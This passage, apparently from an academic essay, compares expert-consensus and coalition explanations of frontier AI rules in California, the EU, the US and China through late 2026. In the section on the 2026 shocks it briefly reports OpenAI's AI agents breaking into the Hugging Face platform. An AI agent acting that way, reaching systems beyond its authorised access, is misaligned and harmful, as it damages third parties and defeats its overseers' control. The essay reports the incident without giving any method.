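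The governor also criticised the bill's evidence. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but would not accept a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. In a California State Senate press release, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that leading AI experts had helped to write it and denied that it lacked an empirical basis. Both politicians claimed scientific support, as policymakers did in the biotechnology disputes that Jasanoff studied.

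Newsom may have had other reasons. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* points out that he had signed an agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia the month before and introduced several uses of AI in state services, which raised doubts about how much he wanted to regulate AI. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and several other Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi found it hard to reconcile the veto with Newsom's statement that safety protocols must be adopted, because the bill's main effect was to make companies adopt them.

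Newsom then asked Li and other experts to develop the analysis he wanted. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A coalition theorist might say that Newsom had chosen an expert who already agreed with him about the bill, but the group did not simply repeat Li's objections. Its June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and report dangerous incidents, and it supported outside evaluation and whistleblower protections. Experts on opposite sides of SB 1047 could agree on several of these measures, so the two camps were not completely fixed.

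SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, dropped the shutdown requirement, the yearly audit and the general duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. It kept whistleblower protection and the published safety plan. This fits the framework's prediction that people give up details before core beliefs. Wiener still believed that the most capable models might cause a catastrophe and that California should act, but he accepted weaker means of preventing it.

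The veto message does little to explain why Newsom signed the second bill. He had criticised SB 1047 for singling out large, expensive models, yet SB 53 also applies only to the largest models, and its main duties apply only to large companies. The expert report may have persuaded him that size was a reasonable test, or he may have objected less to it once the duties were lighter. The second explanation seems more likely because the duties changed much more than the test did.

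Newsom was governor throughout, and Democrats controlled the legislature, so the difference between 2024 and 2025 did not come from an election or a different national tradition. The contrast between California and the EU also depended partly on Newsom's veto of SB 1047. If he had signed it, California would have had a shutdown requirement that the EU's Code lacks, and its law would look less like the mild alternative to the EU's.

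### How AI became a partisan issue

The SB 1047 dispute divided Democrats. In other states, AI sometimes divided the two parties, but usually not at first. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. They found that 65% preferred to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Given a choice between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern.

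The parties disagreed more about what to do. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. They also differed about uses of AI that touched on older disputes. For example, 51% of Democrats but 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

Only about 2% of the legislators Jacobson and colleagues invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Nobody from California responded. To see how legislators behaved in practice, the researchers also studied laws passed between 2019 and 2022 in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

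An Idaho bill would have required proof that algorithms used to decide whether to release defendants before trial were free of racial bias. Some legislators denied that there was such a problem. The sponsor, a Republican, shifted the argument to whether the public could see how the algorithms worked, and an amendment removed the requirement about bias. The bill then passed unanimously. One of its strongest supporters was a trade group for bail insurers, who stood to lose business if the algorithms helped more defendants go free without bail. This case shows that an industry can support AI regulation when AI threatens its business.

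Illinois began with a law, supported by both parties, that made employers tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. When legislators proposed in 2021 that some employers also report applicants' race, a small group of Republicans voted against the change, even though it had no means of enforcement.

In Colorado, the sides shifted quickly. In 2021 a bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, with insurers on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. A year later, some of the Republicans who had opposed it voted to restrict facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, whereas none had testified about the insurance bill. Their testimony may have helped, but the bill also faced weaker opposition, with only two witnesses speaking against it.

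Jacobson and colleagues call one tactic behind these results "subsystem shopping". AI did not yet have its own policy subsystem, so campaigners could present a bill as part of whichever field gave it the best chance. The Colorado bill, for instance, concerned schools as well as the police, which made the debate less like an ordinary fight over criminal justice.

This early period is evidence against explaining AI laws by long-standing coalitions. If the same legislators change sides depending on how a bill's supporters describe it, their beliefs about AI regulation are probably not very settled. The framework's defenders can reply that coalitions take time to form in a new field, and Jacobson and colleagues think the sides have since become more fixed. However, they studied only bills that became law, so they may have missed bills that partisan conflict blocked.

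The cases also suggest one reason American frontier laws leave out rights and discrimination. Idaho's bill became easier to pass when its supporters stopped talking about racial bias, and a law about mass casualties avoids that argument. But this explains SB 53 poorly, because California Democrats had enough votes to pass a law without Republican support.

### Where the developers are

Governments might choose different rules because they have different interests, even if the same kind of coalition would win everywhere. The most obvious difference is that only some host frontier developers. A host bears more of the cost of regulation, so it should be less willing to regulate.

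The EU questionnaire offers some support for this explanation. The gap in concern between businesses and other organisations was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Businesses' estimated concern was about 4.1 out of 5 in the countries with the weakest sectors, compared with 3.8 in those with the strongest. The difference is small, but it suggests that where the industry is located affects the politics of regulating it.

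Location predicts the laws themselves less reliably. Of the nine regimes compared earlier, five fit the explanation. The United States, Britain and China host leading developers and have no binding national frontier law, while New York and Illinois have such laws and none of the largest developers' headquarters. California and Japan do not fit, since California has both the companies and a law, and Japan has neither. The EU and South Korea could count either way, because they have domestic developers but also regulate many foreign ones. New York and Illinois copied much of California's law, so they are not really separate tests. Without them, the explanation fits only three of the five clear cases.

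Companies also try to change what governments want. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, for example by promoting arguments against regulation, and ten said companies influenced academic research. None of the experts came from industry, and their answers show how common a concern is, not how often the influence succeeds. Many of the same companies also lobbied in Brussels, so if lobbying explains why American rules are weaker, there must be a reason it worked better in the United States.

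### Legal tradition and the French and German positions

A second possibility is that governments regulate AI the way they regulate other things. European governments have been more willing than American ones to act on uncertain risks, and EU law gives fundamental rights a prominent place. The EU's definition of systemic risk mentions those rights, and this legal background probably explains that better than any account of which expert coalition won in 2023. People on both sides had to work within EU law.

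Legal tradition is less able to explain changes over time. American legal culture was much the same in January 2025 as in October 2023, but the federal government had reversed its policy. California's legislature passed both SB 1047 and SB 53 under the same constitution.

Comparing EU countries provides another test, because they share much of their law. In *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, Haziyev (2025) compared French and German policy using legislative texts, national strategies and public statements. He argues that France's centralised state and its wish for strategic autonomy led it to favour innovation, especially in general-purpose models, so that Europe would depend less on foreign companies. He attributes Germany's more cautious approach, which emphasises legal clarity and accountability, to its federal structure, coordinated economy and debates about ethics.

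The two governments agreed, however, on the rules for the most capable models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy issued a joint paper on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. They opposed legally binding duties for these models and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with American developers. This shared commercial interest explains the joint paper better than different national traditions do.

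The three governments did not get their way. The European Parliament wanted binding rules, and the final Act imposed them on the most capable models. France and Germany are now subject to duties that both had resisted. A researcher who inferred from each country's rules which side had won there would be wrong about both. The relevant contest took place at EU level, where the Parliament could hold out against some of the largest member states.

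### Rivalry and changes of government

Competition between the United States and China gives both governments a reason not to slow their own developers. Opponents of SB 1047 used this argument when they warned that the bill would harm American competitiveness. Kalish gives great-power rivalry as the main reason AI safety experts had little lasting influence in either country.

Rivalry cannot explain why California regulates developers more strictly than the federal government does, since both deal with the same companies and the same Chinese competitors. Rivalry also seems to discourage some rules, particularly those that would delay a release, and encourage others. A government that sees AI as a strategic technology may want to test models for dangerous capabilities and control who can use them, as the Trump administration did with Mythos.

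Changes of government provide the strongest evidence for the coalition account. President Trump rescinded Biden's order as soon as he took office, and no scientific discovery can explain that decision. Different people were now interpreting the same evidence about AI. At the Paris summit the next month, Vice-President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

Sabatier and Weible count elections among the shocks that move power between coalitions, so they would not regard this explanation as a rival to theirs. Knowing whether Trump's advisers held different beliefs about AI or simply wanted to undo what Biden had done would help separate the two explanations. The administration's partial return to Biden's policies in 2026 suggests that some of its opposition to them was not very deep.

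A new government does not always bring new rules. Britain's Labour government, elected in July 2024, has still not passed the frontier AI law it promised. California changed its policy without a change of government. Elections explain the clearest reversal in American federal policy, but not most of the differences between the nine regimes.

### What a comparative study would need

No published study appears to have used the same questions to compare beliefs about AI policy across several countries over time. To do this, researchers would need to ask officials, experts, companies and campaigners in each country which harms matter, what causes them and how far governments should intervene, and also whom they themselves work with.

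Some of the questions already exist. The EU's questionnaire measured concern about AI and support for mandatory rules, and Jacobson and colleagues took many of their questions from an earlier survey of experts and the public. The questions would need careful translation because the meaning of "safety" differs so much between Chinese and English policy documents.

If answers on a five-point scale had a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of one point, researchers would need about 100 people in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point difference between two countries. Six countries would require about 600 people, which is manageable. The harder problem is that six countries are too few to rule out every other cause of difference. Repeating the survey every year or two would help, because researchers could then also compare each country with its own past.

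The coalition account predicts that the people in power in two places will hold different policy core beliefs before they legislate, and that their laws will differ in the same direction as their beliefs. If they hold the same beliefs but pass different laws, institutions or national interests are a better explanation. The account would also be weaker if officials changed their stated beliefs only after a law had passed, since they might be defending a decision they had made for other reasons.

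To test how people judge evidence, researchers could describe the same safety test to supporters and opponents of strict rules, telling half of each group that the model passed and the other half that it failed. If supporters rated the test as more reliable when the model failed, and opponents rated it as more reliable when the model passed, they would be filtering evidence as Sabatier and Weible expect. If both groups gave the test the same rating regardless of the result, they would share a validity standard despite disagreeing about policy.

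In China, people might not feel free to criticise official policy in a survey, and public documents would mostly show the government's position. Researchers have also missed the chance to survey people before the first frontier laws passed, but they could partly reconstruct earlier beliefs from submissions to the EU's consultations and letters about SB 1047. They could still run a first survey before Congress decides whether to replace the state laws.

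## Where the two accounts blur

A survey of beliefs about AI policy could test the two accounts only if researchers could tell an expert community from a coalition. Often they can't, because scientists form alliances with campaigners and companies, expert communities have their own factions, and one alliance may work in several countries at once.

### Experts and campaigners

David Toke raised part of this problem in the journal *Politics* in 1999. According to Dunlop's reply, Toke argued that Haas gave experts too much credit for shaping what governments want, and interest groups and social movements too little. Toke blamed a positivist outlook, in which scientists discover the truth and everyone else passes it on. He thought this outlook had led two case studies in the 1992 special issue to marginalise environmental groups.

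Dunlop replies that Haas never claims the experts are right. A community's consensus is only what its members accept for the time being, after debate, retesting and peer review. The atmospheric scientists, for example, promoted the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone before anyone had confirmed it. They warned that the damage might be irreversible if the United States waited for proof. Bengio later made much the same argument for SB 1047.

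Dunlop uses Haas's own test to separate experts from campaigners. A group counts as expert if it would withdraw its advice when new findings undermined its causal beliefs. This test is hard to use because nobody can see how a group responds to contrary findings until some appear. It may also give different answers for different claims. A researcher who says AI models help novices make biological weapons could withdraw the claim if uplift studies found no effect. Experimental results would not settle a theoretical argument like Yampolskiy's. A flaw in the theory might still change his mind, but an outsider would struggle to tell an expert like him from a campaigner.

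Dunlop agrees with Toke that the theory has a real weakness, which is that Haas says little about how experts deal with other groups. But she thinks Toke mistook the cause, which she attributes to a lack of rigorous case studies. She draws on James Sebenius, who argued in the 1992 issue that an expert community starts as a "natural coalition" of people who already agree, then gains influence by bargaining with others until it becomes a "winning coalition".

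Dunlop suggests that this may have happened with whaling. Cetologists had lost influence by the 1970s and may have deliberately joined forces with environmentalists, whose view of the problem was gaining ground. She gives no direct evidence that the two groups made a deal.

Dunlop defends Haas's theory but would make it more like Sabatier's coalition framework, which ranks beliefs by how firmly people hold them. If a community can change its policy aim without giving up its causal beliefs, it can compromise with allies and still be an expert community.

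In the campaign for SB 1047, Bengio and Hinton were on the same side as Anthropic and several campaign groups. If Newsom had signed the bill, political scientists could reasonably have credited either the experts or the whole alliance. In her later review, Dunlop notes that studies of such alliances usually adopt the coalition framework, which leaves the expert community explaining little on its own. To isolate the experts' contribution, a researcher would need to know what their allies would have demanded without them.

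### Factions and alliances across borders

An expert community can also look like a coalition from the inside, as Adler found with the factions in American arms control. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) describes the same community as a group of technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems and maintained close agreement on concrete policy goals. A group with agreed goals, internal factions and opponents fits the definition of an advocacy coalition about as well as it fits Haas's definition of an expert community.

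Apparent agreement can also depend on a few people. Dunlop's review cites van Waarden and Drahos's study of a community of legal scholars, where it mattered who made a point as well as what the point was. AI policy may have a similar hierarchy. Bengio has helped lead the International AI Safety Report, the European Code and the UN's scientific panel. Agreement among these three is therefore weaker evidence of consensus than agreement among groups with no leader in common.

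Coalitions, for their part, can make rules more alike by working in several countries. In the earlier calculation, two independent contests with evenly matched sides produced the same policy half the time. Suppose instead that there is a probability *r* that one international alliance decides both contests, and that otherwise they remain independent. If the protective side wins with probability *p*, the chance of a match is

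*r* + (1 − *r*)[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²].

With *p* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.4, the policies match 70% of the time, even if the experts agree on nothing. Companies and campaign groups worked on both the European Code and the American state bills, so *r* is probably above zero, but nobody has tried to estimate it.

Governments are also forming groups. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in June 2026 supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. These groups are not advocacy coalitions in Sabatier's sense, because their members are states. Neither document sets rules for frontier models, but if each group later adopts common rules, policies could become more alike within the groups and less alike between them. A single measure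 of convergence across all countries would not show this.

### Four combinations of expertise and rules

Experts can agree or disagree, and rules can be similar or different. Each of the four combinations has at least one plausible mechanism.

| | Similar rules | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts agree** | The same advice reaches several governments, and they accept it. *AI example:* the EU and California both use training compute as a first filter. | Governments hear the same advice but face different costs or opponents. *AI example:* experts advised both the EU and California to require outside evaluation, and only the EU did, with exceptions. |
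| **Experts disagree** | People accept one measure for different reasons, governments copy each other, or the same side wins everywhere. *AI example:* the EU and California both expect developers to publish safety frameworks. | Governments listen to rival experts, or different coalitions win. *Possible AI example:* the EU set its compute threshold at 10^25 operations and California at 10^26. |

The example of different rules and divided experts is the least certain, because nobody has shown that the EU and California chose different numbers because they listened to different experts. A clearer case from health policy is Youde's study of South Africa, described in Dunlop's review, in which a "counter-epistemic community" challenged the established experts on AIDS. The two groups understood the disease in fundamentally different ways and recommended radically different policies.

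A rule's classification also depends on how a researcher describes it. The compute threshold, for example, fits three of the four cells. Experts agree on using a threshold to choose which models a rule covers, and the rules are similar in this respect. They disagree on the number, which differs between the EU and California but is similar across California, New York and Illinois.

Comparing the rows would be more useful than looking at any single cell, which cannot show which account is right. If shared knowledge matters, similar rules should be more common where experts agree. Suppose rules are similar for 7 of 10 provisions on which experts agree and for 5 of 10 on which they disagree. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its standard error is about 21 points, so it could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, a researcher would need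 roughly 90 provisions in each row. Frontier AI laws do not have that many separate provisions, and copied ones should not count as independent evidence.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called a settlement of this kind an "incompletely theorised agreement". People agree on what to do while leaving open the question of why. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what such agreements have made possible, and propose the same approach for AI policy.

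Stix and Maas wanted to bring together researchers concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those concerned with much more advanced systems. For instance, both groups might support limits on publishing research that criminals could misuse, one to prevent fraud against vulnerable people and the other because it sees danger in developing advanced AI in the open. Stix and Maas recommend setting aside a theoretical dispute when it seems intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. They acknowledge that some people would deny that AI policy is urgent enough to justify this.

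Stix and Maas wrote before safety frameworks became common, but their idea fits these frameworks well. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20% might support a law requiring developers to publish frameworks because it makes them say in advance when they would hold a model back. Someone who puts the chance near zero might support the same law to learn what companies are doing about hackers. A developer might accept it because the alternatives are worse. CSIS infers from two light-touch, industry-backed texts that companies prefer flexible frameworks that let them keep making their own decisions.

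These people would not form an epistemic community by Haas's definition, because they don't share causal beliefs. They would not be an advocacy coalition either, because they disagree about how serious the problem is, which is a policy core belief. Yet a minister who consulted them would hear unanimous advice to require frameworks. Stix and Maas list this as an advantage, because they think policymakers may treat a visibly divided field as a set of interest groups. Unanimous advice does help anyone who wants a law, but a researcher who later finds similar laws in two countries would be wrong to infer that experts there agreed about the risk.

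The main objection is that such an agreement is shallow and may break when someone has to enforce it. Suppose a model reaches a capability that its developer named as dangerous, and the promised safeguards are only partly ready. People who fear extinction would want the developer to withhold the model, while those who worry mainly about ordinary misuse might accept a release with extra monitoring. Both groups supported the framework, but it said only that safeguards should be "adequate", and they never discussed what that meant.

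Stix and Maas warn that an agreement may be brittle, because nobody knows which future question will end it, and that it may cut short a debate that would have led everyone to a better policy. They worry most about agreements on vague principles, which hide a disagreement without producing any action. They propose agreeing on specific measures, such as a certificate for products that pass named tests, and treating the agreement as temporary.

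That answer works better for some rules than for others. California officials often don't need to estimate the chance of extinction to decide whether a developer has published and followed its framework, provided that the framework is specific. The European Commission may also have to decide whether a developer has reduced a risk enough, and people with very different estimates of the risk will probably disagree about that. California's rule should be easier to enforce without a common theory, but that is partly because it lets each company decide how demanding its promises are.

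### What governments did after the shocks of 2026

A change of policy after a crisis fits both accounts, so the events of 2026 don't offer a direct test between them. Supporters of Haas can point to officials seeking advice, and supporters of the coalition account to shifts in power.

After the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, the White House considered compulsory review. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a process at the time in which developers' models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The June order made the scheme voluntary. The new testing agreements that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed with three companies suggest that officials wanted technical advice. But opponents of regulation kept enough influence to stop the review from becoming compulsory.

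The order's terms lend some support to the coalition account. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of the scheme. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consultative role. The order does not mention testing, and the only purpose it gives for the government's early access is to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials who mainly wanted expert knowledge would probably have said more about what they hoped to learn. But the two security agencies have their own experts, and Mythos was alarming chiefly because it could find software flaws.

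In July, many of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes growing pressure from federal agencies after this and other breaches. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. But Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the incident may not have caused it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also warned that companies might use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep out competitors.

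The White House responded on 29 September with the Accord on Super Intelligence, its preferred term for AI. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed it. The companies promised four layers of control:

- controls on models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computer systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
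- an outside auditor to check them independently
- an independent committee of the board to review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems

The accord has no formal means of enforcement, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies over regulating them.

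The list of threats could easily have come from expert advice. Biological, chemical and cyber risks appear in most expert assessments, and the July break-in involved unintended access. The voluntary form looks more like the work of a coalition. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the administration chose "self-policing" amid mounting calls for regulation.

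Both accounts could therefore be right about different parts of the accord. In her review, Dunlop points out that officials can control the ends of a policy while relying on experts for the means. Her examples include the Delors Committee, whose experts worked out how to create a European monetary union that political leaders already wanted. Similarly, the administration may have first decided against binding rules and then used expert ideas about which dangers companies should monitor.

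On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. According to Crowell & Moring, it is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The list does not include independent scientists, though some may belong to those groups. The Force, which has Ferguson as a vice-chair, is also considering whether AI companies could be held responsible for wrongdoing under existing liability law.

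Officials met the signatories again on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Republicans had lost ground in the November midterm elections by the time of the meeting, but the arrangement was still voluntary.

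Some of what followed the shocks was not a response to them. The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect a few weeks after the break-in, but the EU had set that date in 2024.

### The agreement between the United States and China

In September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, but their governments used different terms. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), while China's foreign ministry called the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

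The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

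This looks like an incompletely theorised agreement, in which both governments can endorse human control without having the same danger in mind. Bessent was describing how armed forces should use software, while Xi's phrase could also cover a system that escapes its operators' control.

The two governments also have a practical reason to talk that doesn't depend on agreeing about AI risk. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how, if AI agents broke into sensitive infrastructure, either government would convince the other that it had not ordered the attack. A government might want a hotline for that reason even if it thought extinction from AI was impossible.

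Meanwhile, the rivalry continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected. One analyst told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### Details that could separate the two readings

Several facts that were still unknown in early December would help show whether shared expertise influenced the US–China hotline agreement. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked how the agreement would define an "incident" and who would staff each end of the hotline. If technical staff answer it and use a definition that experts in both countries had already worked out, shared expertise probably had some influence. If security officials answer it and decide case by case what counts, the hotline is more likely to be ordinary crisis diplomacy.

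For the June order, the best evidence would be the drafts and a record of who asked for each change. The expert account would gain support if officials dropped compulsory review after CAISI's evaluators advised that it was unnecessary, and the coalition account would gain support if they dropped it after companies or other officials objected, while the technical advice stayed the same. The same records could show whether anyone had asked CAISI for advice.

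Early 2027 may offer a slightly better test, because the new Congress takes office in January and the Super Intelligence Force is due to report around the start of February. A federal law passed soon after the Republican losses, with no new evidence, would suggest that power had mattered more than advice. If the administration adopted binding rules because of the report, that would be better evidence for the expert account, since the same people would still be running the administration. But if Congress acts after the report comes out, its new members, the new advice or both could be the cause.

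The accord itself could provide the clearest case. If an outside auditor found that a company's controls did not work, and the company still wanted to release its model, the experts' advice would conflict with the company's interests and the administration would have to choose between them.
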